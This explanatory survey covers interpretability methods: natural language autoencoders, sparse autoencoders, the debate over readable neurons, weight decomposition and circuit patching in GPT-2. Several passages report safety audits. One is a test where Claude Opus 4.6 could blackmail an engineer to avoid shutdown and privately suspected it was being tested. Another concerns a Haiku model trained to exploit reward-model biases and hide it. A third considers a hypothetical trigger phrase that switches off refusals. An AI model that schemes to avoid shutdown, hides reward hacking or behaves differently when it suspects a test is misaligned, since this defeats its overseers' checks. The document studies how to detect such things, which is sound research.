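A question can also bias an oracle's answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian may answer yes because that sounds plausible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that describes an activation without needing a specific question.

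A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of one token's embedding and writes an explanation $z$ of four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$, reads $z$ and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

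where AR is the reconstructor and $\bar h$ is the average activation. The fraction of variance explained, or FVE, is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always returns the average.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as a token. Training therefore starts with guesses by Claude Opus 4.5 about what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of many short texts. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses when given the activations, and the reconstructor learns to map them back to the activations. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

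In the joint training that follows, the verbalizer writes explanations for each activation and the reconstructor turns them into vectors. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations that lead to close reconstructions, while regression improves the reconstructor. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its initial style, since nothing else in the objective requires readable text. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

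On five tests where the researchers could predict what the activations should contain, the explanations became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. The Opus NLA's classification score, for example, rose from 83 to 86 per cent. To check whether the two copies had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French. These changes reduced FVE only a little, so most of the usable information seems to be in the explanations' ordinary meaning.

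The explanations can also reveal information that a model fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B did better when given NLA explanations of its own activations than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either input, so a stronger model would not have needed the activations.

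### What the explanations of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested

Anthropic used the method while checking Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The explanations referred to Russian well before the reply and before any obvious cue in the prompt. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In another case, a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Opus had relied on an answer it calculated earlier, and a separate analysis of its features supported this.

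Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited explanations to intervene on the model. When Opus was about to finish a couplet, the explanation of its activation included "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. They changed this to "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When the intervention was strong enough, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit", but the intended change worked only about half the time.

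In a similar experiment, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones. Opus usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation, and applying the difference in the same way, made odd answers more common. The tendency to give even numbers was fragile and did not appear on Anthropic's public service.

The most important case concerned unspoken suspicion of being tested. In one safety test, Opus had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined, and in the example the researchers analysed, it never mentioned a test. But the explanations contained phrases such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

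To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Opus's responses and counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those Opus never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16 per cent on a test of destructive coding and 26 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1 per cent in real chats.

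A transcript counts as aware if the grader flags any one of its 50 explanations, so even a small error rate can inflate the result. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, about 5 per cent of transcripts would count as aware. The low rate in real chats suggests that such mistakes are rare there, but they could be more common in text that resembles a test.

Nobody can check directly whether Opus believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its suspicion. Measured awareness rose when they added a direction associated with being tested to its activations, and fell when they subtracted it. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried, although several differences were within the noise.

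Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. They argue that this state could represent how artificial the prompt looks, or the format of a benchmark, instead of a belief about being tested. The objection is fair because rewriting a prompt to be more realistic would change those features too.

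### A model trained to misbehave

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a known hidden motive. It was trained on fake research describing 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An automated auditor had to discover that the odd behaviours all served to exploit reward models.

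Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, against less than 3 per cent for auditors with other tools. The NLA mainly helped them connect the behaviours to a common cause and did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found.

This NLA's own training data did not include the fake research, but both of its halves began as copies of the misbehaving model, which had already learned it. The verbalizer could therefore have supplied some of the incriminating detail from its weights. An NLA built from the original model would be a useful comparison. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that such NLAs work on lightly retrained versions of a model with little loss of FVE.

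### Invented details and good reconstructions

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. The explanation for the rabbit couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Another explanation, for a passage on Korean historical records, cited a source that was not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading the explanations for themes and checking any conclusion by other means.

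The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. This is possible because a false detail can still help the reconstructor recover the activation. If the verbalizer names the same Korean king whenever it receives an activation from a text about his dynasty, even if the text doesn't mention him, the reconstructor can learn to treat the name as a label for the dynasty.

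Removing true claims increased the reconstruction error more than removing false ones, but the effect was noisy. Removing false claims related to the text also increased the error more than removing unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that reconstruction rewards closeness to the right activation rather than truth. They imagine an explanation that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to identify the activation, the second could be false without lowering the score.

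Claims about the model's reasoning are also the hardest to check. The removal experiment covered only claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the explanation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites similar evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed much the same method. His explanations matched the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better.

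Bazzani and Mossing improved accuracy by briefly rewarding true claims and penalising false ones at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. They also found that prolonged ordinary training made explanations less informative about mathematical methods and historical periods, even though reconstruction kept improving.

### Predicting what would change an answer

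If these descriptions explain why a model behaved as it did, they should help people predict what would change its behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on unexpected behaviours that arose without a planted motive. For example, Gemma 3 misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts when two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

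An AI system read each transcript and predicted whether a proposed change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it also had access to activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders (which split activations into features). The NLA explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly connected the two as cause and effect for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that altered the behaviour. The tools may be more useful for finding planted motives than for explaining ordinary mistakes. The system could only read activations, so the result does not apply to methods that intervene on them.

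### When a reading finds nothing

A linear probe can fail to detect information that the activations contain. Suppose two numbers in the residual stream are each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and a property holds exactly when they match. A linear probe trained on these two numbers would assign the property a probability of 0.5 in every case, even though their product is 1 when the property holds and −1 when it doesn't.

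The information may also be at another layer. NLAs trained on a layer about halfway through the misbehaving Haiku model produced explanations that mentioned reward-model bias, but those trained on a layer two thirds of the way through did not. For six secret words in Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing's NLA recovered the word more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it was trained on.

The results also depend on which tokens the activations come from. In the same secret-word experiments, the word appeared far more often in explanations of activations from the start of the model's reply than from elsewhere. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last token's activation, and 2.10 when it received the last 50.

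The scoring rule can also make a successful method look like a failure. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "No". The gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated positive from negative cases well, with an AUC of 0.83.

In the blackmail test of Opus 4.6, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, so researchers knew the information was present. The NLA still detected awareness in fewer transcripts than simply reading the text did. Some misses could be due to sampling only fifty random tokens from a response of several thousand, but the explanations showed no sign of awareness even at tokens right beside the relevant sentence.

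## Whether a model's activity can be split into meaningful parts

Probes can find only the properties someone thought to look for, and natural language autoencoders mix real information with invented details. A more ambitious plan is to split a model's activity into parts that each have one meaning, and label them all. Researchers could then search the labels for things nobody expected, such as a part that becomes active when the model misleads a user. They disagree about what the right parts are, and the dispute grew much sharper in late 2026.

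### Neurons with more than one job

Neurons are the obvious parts to try first, because the network computes a number for each one. Sharkey and colleagues describe how early researchers studied the neurons of image classifiers one at a time, much as some neuroscientists treated the nerve cell as the basic unit of the brain. They then found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several kinds of thing. For example, a well-known neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Attention heads can be polysemantic too, so studying larger components doesn't remove the problem.

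*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a 2023 study of language models, trained probes that could use only a fixed number of neurons. Some single neurons were highly relevant to one feature of the text, but early layers represented features with combinations of several neurons.

### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been the superposition hypothesis, that features outnumber dimensions and so have overlapping directions. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic used toy networks to show why this can pay off. Each toy network compresses a list of feature values $x_i$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to recover the values:

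$$h = \sum_i x_i w_i, \qquad \hat x_i = \operatorname{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i).$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $b_i$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards accurate recovery.

Suppose three features, A, B and C, have to share two dimensions, and each feature is either 0 or 1. The network can place their directions 120 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, the dot product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5. With the constants at zero, the network recovers the following values.

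| Active features | A reads | B reads | C reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the readings for B and C would be −0.5, but ReLU sets them to 0, so the recovery is perfect. When A and B are both active, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. When all three are active, they cancel out.

This arrangement works well if the features seldom coincide. With each active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in

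$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725,$$

or about 0.7 per cent of cases. The average squared error, added up over the three features, is about 0.004. A network that stored A and B perfectly and always read C as 0 would have an error of 0.05, more than 12 times as large. If each feature were active half the time, though, sharing would give an error of 0.56 and dropping C only 0.5. So superposition suits features that are rarely active, as many properties of text are. Few passages have anything to do with DNA.

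The toy networks learned arrangements like this. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how two neurons can represent five concepts, and how Anthropic trained a small network that had to store 400 features in 30 neurons. Large models have many more dimensions. Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3-8B's residual stream typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in size, so they would interfere much less than A and B do.

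If one of the two dimensions in the example is a neuron that lines up with A, it receives 1 from A and −0.5 from B or C, so it responds to all three features. Superposition therefore produces polysemantic neurons, but they can also occur without it. Suppose one feature adds 0.7 to each of two neurons, and another adds 0.7 to the first and subtracts 0.7 from the second. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the features' directions are at right angles and two dimensions are enough to hold them. The researchers also designed the toy networks' task to require storing many rare and unrelated features, and a language model's task may be different.

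### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

If features are overlapping directions, somebody has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that looks for them without labels. For an activation $x$ it computes

$$f_k = \operatorname{ReLU}(e_k \cdot x + c_k), \qquad \hat x = d_0 + \sum_k f_k\, d_k ,$$

and training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k .$$

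The first equation is the encoder, which computes how active each feature $k$ is. The directions $d_k$ form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than $x$ has dimensions. The second equation rebuilds the activation by adding up the active directions. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on activity, which pushes the SAE to use few features at a time, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Each $d_k$ has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by making the directions long and the activities tiny. After training, people or AI systems look at the texts that activate each feature most and write a label for it.

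Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) reports an early success. In a small model, an SAE split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features for properties such as DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. Most of these properties could not be seen by looking at any single neuron.

The next year, Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. According to a summary in the forum thread *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, features responded to the same concept across languages and in text and images, and related concepts had neighbouring features. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, was close to features for other things in San Francisco and California. When the researchers held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This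 is causal evidence that the feature's direction affects what Claude writes, though pushing very hard along a mixture of several directions might have had a similar effect. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, by the interpretability start-up Goodfire, described SAEs as the most successful tools of their kind so far.

### Reasons to doubt the dictionary

An SAE is trained to find a compact description of the activations, and the features in that description may differ from the ones the network uses. In the three-feature example, the directions of A and B add up to a vector of length 1 that points exactly away from C. An SAE with room for six features could therefore give each pair, such as "A and B", its own direction and rebuild every activation with one active feature. A dictionary of only A, B and C needs two active features for every pair, which doubles the penalty. The six-feature dictionary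 so has a lower loss, even though only three features generated the data.

In language models, Chanin and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that a feature for words beginning with S could fail to respond to "short", because the SAE had a separate feature for "short" that also carried the information about its first letter. Anyone who relied on the first feature's label would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin also argues that SAEs can reconstruct activations well without removing polysemanticity.

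SAEs also leave part of a model's activity unexplained. Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) pointed out that replacing a model's residual stream at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model predict text about as badly as one trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Studying circuits requires SAEs at several layers, which may make the predictions even worse.

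The usual way of reporting the damage hid this. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 10 when researchers set the layer to zero, and is 2.4 with the SAE in place. By the usual measure, the SAE has "recovered" 95 per cent of the loss, but the typical probability of the correct next token has still fallen by a third. Leo Gao of OpenAI agreed with Bushnaq that such figures are misleading, and suggested judging SAEs both by reconstruction and by how well people can explain their features. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also agreed, but said that converting loss into computing power is difficult and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

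The dictionary also depends on chance. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each had only 30 per cent of their features in common. Some kinds of SAE were more consistent. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a practical way to divide up the activations and shouldn't be taken as a full list of the features the model uses.

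SAEs find plausible features even in networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this among several such false positives, citing a 2025 study in which Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and had an automated system label the features. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for trained transformers. As with the probes on random versions of BERT, the SAE may be picking up which words are in the input. A good labelling score is therefore weak evidence that a feature matters to the model, though the result doesn't show that features from trained models are equally meaningless. Heap and colleagues recommended also measuring how abstract the features are.

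These problems would matter less if SAEs worked better than other methods in practice, but in March 2025 Google DeepMind published disappointing results. Its researchers tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. A probe that could use about 20 SAE features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and no single feature was adequate even on the training data. A probe on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar requests than one on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded something useful. The team moved much of its effort to other work. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Chris Potts of Stanford University cites a similar result on AxBench, a test of how well methods detect and steer concepts, where SAEs did worse than simple baselines. He also repeats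 the complaint that training SAEs is more art than science.

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons favour probes because they start from a concept somebody has already labelled, while SAEs are for finding things nobody had thought to label. In June 2026, Anthropic still described SAEs as valuable for characterising safety-relevant behaviour, although a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words.

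One of its remedies is to average the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the SAE trained on averages concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A judge model preferred the averaged features as a complete description of the turn 77 per cent of the time. They were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74 per cent accuracy against 95 per cent for the ordinary features.

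This is a good defence of using SAEs to find leads. They can be sometimes wrong and still useful, provided that someone checks the leads. But accepting this defence means giving up the original hope that the dictionary would list the model's own parts.

### The claim that neurons were readable all along

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons and that most neurons are legible. If so, researchers could study the network directly, without needing a second network to untangle it. The essay attracted attention partly because Cammarata had helped produce the original evidence for superposition.

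In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads this combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. He has also reinterpreted the neuron for cats and cars, which he now thinks responds to a V shape they share (*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, 2026).

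His best evidence comes from retraining the classifier. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. When he used later improvements in network design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If unrelated features share neurons because space is short, this sharing should have been most common in the smallest networks. Instead, those networks represented broader concepts, such as using a single neuron for all kinds of car. This is a problem for the superposition account of image models. It may not apply to language models, because image classifiers are trained to sort pictures into categories that people have named, which makes their last layers unusually likely to match human concepts.

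Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron keeps extending what it detects to something closely related. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would think it detected unrelated things, although each step was reasonable.

For language models, earlier figures were dismal. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic had a person rate the neurons of a one-layer model in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater could form no hypothesis at all. An OpenAI project that he started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B are far more favourable:

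| Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B | Share of neuron poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

In models like Qwen3-32B, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A negative activation adds the opposite vector to the residual stream, so the two signs, called poles, can have different meanings.

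Cammarata presents his essay as a working hypothesis. In small samples, he judged about 97 per cent of neurons to be something other than arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. His percentages depend on the auditor's judgement about which activations are too weak to count and what counts as one job. For example, one neuron activates strongly for the *Titanic* and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines, which an auditor could count as one job with offshoots or as several jobs. Cammarata warns against relying heavily on a single score, and says he included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

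### Experiments on neurons in language models

In November, Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent, so most of what these neurons contribute comes from a small share of strong activations.

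They then sorted each neuron's activations by what caused them and how they affected later components. Most neurons had a single pattern of cause and effect, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Research agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was fairly easy because the passages that activated a neuron were compared with random text. A description as vague as "American places" would probably be enough to tell passages about Colorado from random ones.

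A harder test replaced a neuron's activity with values predicted from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. This is better evidence than a plausible label, because the description has to predict the neuron's activity accurately enough to replace it. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

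Goodfire has a commercial interest in these conclusions. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But researchers elsewhere have reached partly similar results. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons gave as sparse a set of features as SAEs did. They grant that neurons tend to be less interpretable than dictionary features, and argue only that researchers should get as much as they can from neurons before training anything else.

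In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest that neurons used to seem less meaningful than they are because older descriptions covered what activates a neuron but not what it contributes. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one neuron is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron contributes "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

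The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen without training generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had similarly performed worse than trained probes. But neurons steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

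### Objections to the neuron results

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes three researchers who rejected the essay's optimism. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports his view that it uses the word "readable" too loosely. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter remained an open question.

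Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent are less contradictory than they seem, because people can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how the network uses thousands of neurons to write a proof. Similarly, someone can recognise every letter in a Finnish newspaper without being able to read Finnish.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) supports this distinction. It calculates how many neurons each of 23 open models needs for each token, with the 2.9 per cent rise in loss as the limit. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models, by a factor of between 1.4 and about 6. An explanation of one token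 could therefore run to hundreds of thousands of labelled items, too many for anyone to follow unaided, even if each neuron is readable on its own.

The same study raises doubts about how typical Goodfire's model is. Tigges and colleagues left alone the one expert that processes every token. If it is included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. They looked almost as selective when a simple clustering program grouped the same tokens. Tigges and colleagues had not yet checked whether this applies to Goodfire's model, where the router depends much less on which token it receives. Cammarata's 90 per cent figure had not yet been tested directly either.

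testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on the texts that researchers use. A neuron that looks tidy on ordinary documents may behave differently on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, rare tokens that cause glitches, or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. For safety this may be the most important objection, because an average over ordinary text gives almost no weight to the inputs that people worry about most. A rise of 2.9 per cent in average loss could include the complete failure of some rare behaviour.

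Superposition could also exist elsewhere in the model even if its neurons were interpretable. Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons in each layer, and each adds a vector to a residual stream of 5,120 numbers. If those neurons have anything like 25,600 separate meanings, the stream has more meanings to represent than dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Cammarata may therefore be right that neurons are a good place to read a model, and SAE researchers may also be right that the stream is in superposition.

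### Splitting up the weights

SAEs split activations and say little about the weights that produce them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that this makes it hard to edit a model precisely or to predict how it will behave on unfamiliar kinds of text. Their alternative, which they call adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, splits the weights themselves. It writes each matrix as

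$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

Each pair of vectors is a subcomponent that measures how much of the direction $V_c$ is present in its input and adds that amount of $U_c$ to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition. $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out, and training is designed to keep it small.

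A good split should need few subcomponents for any one token. Another network therefore estimates each subcomponent's importance at each position, from 0 to 1, and training pushes these estimates down. To keep them from all falling to zero, VPD wholly or partly removes the subcomponents with low estimates and checks that the model's output stays the same.

Whether a subcomponent appears important can depend on what else is removed with it. Suppose that one subcomponent raises the logit of "Paris" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that tested only their joint removal could classify both as unimportant, even though removing either one alone changes the logit by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that every combination of unimportant subcomponents can be removed with little effect on the output. With only 40 such subcomponents, there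 are about a trillion combinations of complete removals, and random sampling could easily miss one that changes the output a lot. VPD therefore searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Compared with transcoders, which are SAE-like networks that approximate an MLP layer, VPD gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of active parts, and its parts were about as easy to interpret. It also split attention layers into subcomponents that span several heads, which is difficult with most other methods. As a demonstration, the researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons.

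The requirement to survive sabotage is stricter than anything in an SAE's loss, and it addresses the complaint that a dictionary may only describe the data. But the model is nearly 500 times smaller than Qwen3-32B, and the search for harmful combinations only approximates a check of all of them on the texts the researchers used.

### Whether a list of parts could be complete

If the superposition account is right, nobody knows how many features there should be. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although Claude could name them all. A bigger dictionary would probably include more of the boroughs, but it would also split existing features into finer ones, so the total might not level off as dictionaries grow.

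The overlap between two dictionaries can be used to make a rough estimate of the total number of features. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. If two dictionaries of 131,000 features were random samples from a fixed set, an overlap of 30 per cent would imply about 440,000 features in all. This estimate is too low because easily found features are more likely to appear in both dictionaries, and the splitting of features casts doubt on whether there is a fixed set to count.

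A small reconstruction error doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right features either. A feature active on one token in a million could account for the entire activation on that token, yet missing it would add only 0.0001 per cent to the average unexplained variance. Even zero error would not be enough, since the six-feature dictionary for A, B and C reconstructs every activation perfectly but lists the wrong features.

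With neurons, the list of units is complete from the start, and the uncertainty is in the labels instead. Qwen3-32B has 1,638,400 neurons across 64 layers, or about 3.3 million poles. Cammarata estimates that 2 to 4 per cent of these poles, or about 66,000 to 131,000, are not yet understood. The labels for the rest come mainly from strong activations on ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role concerning tornadoes, which a less thorough search could have missed. Even perfect labels wouldn't show what the neurons do in combination, or what the attention heads do.

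Parameter decomposition comes closest to a complete list of parts, because the subcomponents and $\Delta$ add up exactly to the original weights. If a secret phrase switches off a model's refusals, the weights responsible must be somewhere in that sum. But VPD learns how to divide the weights by training on the model's behavior on a set of texts. If the phrase never appears in those texts, nothing in the training favors giving those weights their own subcomponent, and VPD could leave them in $\Delta$ or spread them across subcomponents with harmless-sounding labels.

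## Circuits found by switching components off

Circuit research tries to explain how neurons and attention heads work together to produce an answer, which labels for individual neurons would not explain even if they were all correct. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is thought to carry out a particular task. Researchers look for one by switching components off, or changing their activity, and measuring how the answer changes. The method is similar to deleting words from a prompt, but the changes are made inside the network.

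The most studied circuit in a language model performs a task called indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object.

### Swapping activations between two prompts

A convenient measure of success is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this kind. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

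Activation patching helps to find the components that produce the difference. It takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", and save its activations. The grammar is the same, but no name appears twice, so nothing marks one of them as the answer.
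3. Run the original prompt again, but replace one head's output with the output saved from the corrupted prompt. The later layers then recompute everything that depends on it.

If the logit difference is 3.5 in the first run and 1.5 in the third, the head's original output added 2 points in favour of "Mary". Removing that output tests whether the model needs the head. Researchers can also start from the corrupted prompt and insert the head's original output, which tests whether the head is enough to restore the answer.

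Ablation removes a head's contribution without substituting its output from one particular prompt. The simplest way is to set the head's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the head's usual output. Wang and colleagues instead used the head's average output over sentences that follow the same template but contain three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes information about which name.

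A head can affect the answer directly or by influencing other heads. Wang and colleagues separated these effects with a method they call path patching, which changes only what one chosen later component receives from a head. They began with the heads that act directly on the logits, then looked for the heads that influence those, and so on back towards the input.

### Seven kinds of head

The resulting circuit has 26 heads of seven kinds. Their roles in the example are as follows.

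| Kind of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | At the word after the first "John", records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attends to the first and signals a repetition |
| Induction | At the second "John", attends to the word after the first and also signals a repetition |
| S-inhibition | At the last word, picks up these signals and steers the name movers away from "John" |
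| Name mover | At the last word, attends to "Mary" and raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | Attends to names in a similar way but lowers their logits |
| Backup name mover | Takes over the copying if the name movers stop working |

In effect, GPT-2 finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the other. The negative name movers seem to work against this. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce the penalty for mistakes during training.

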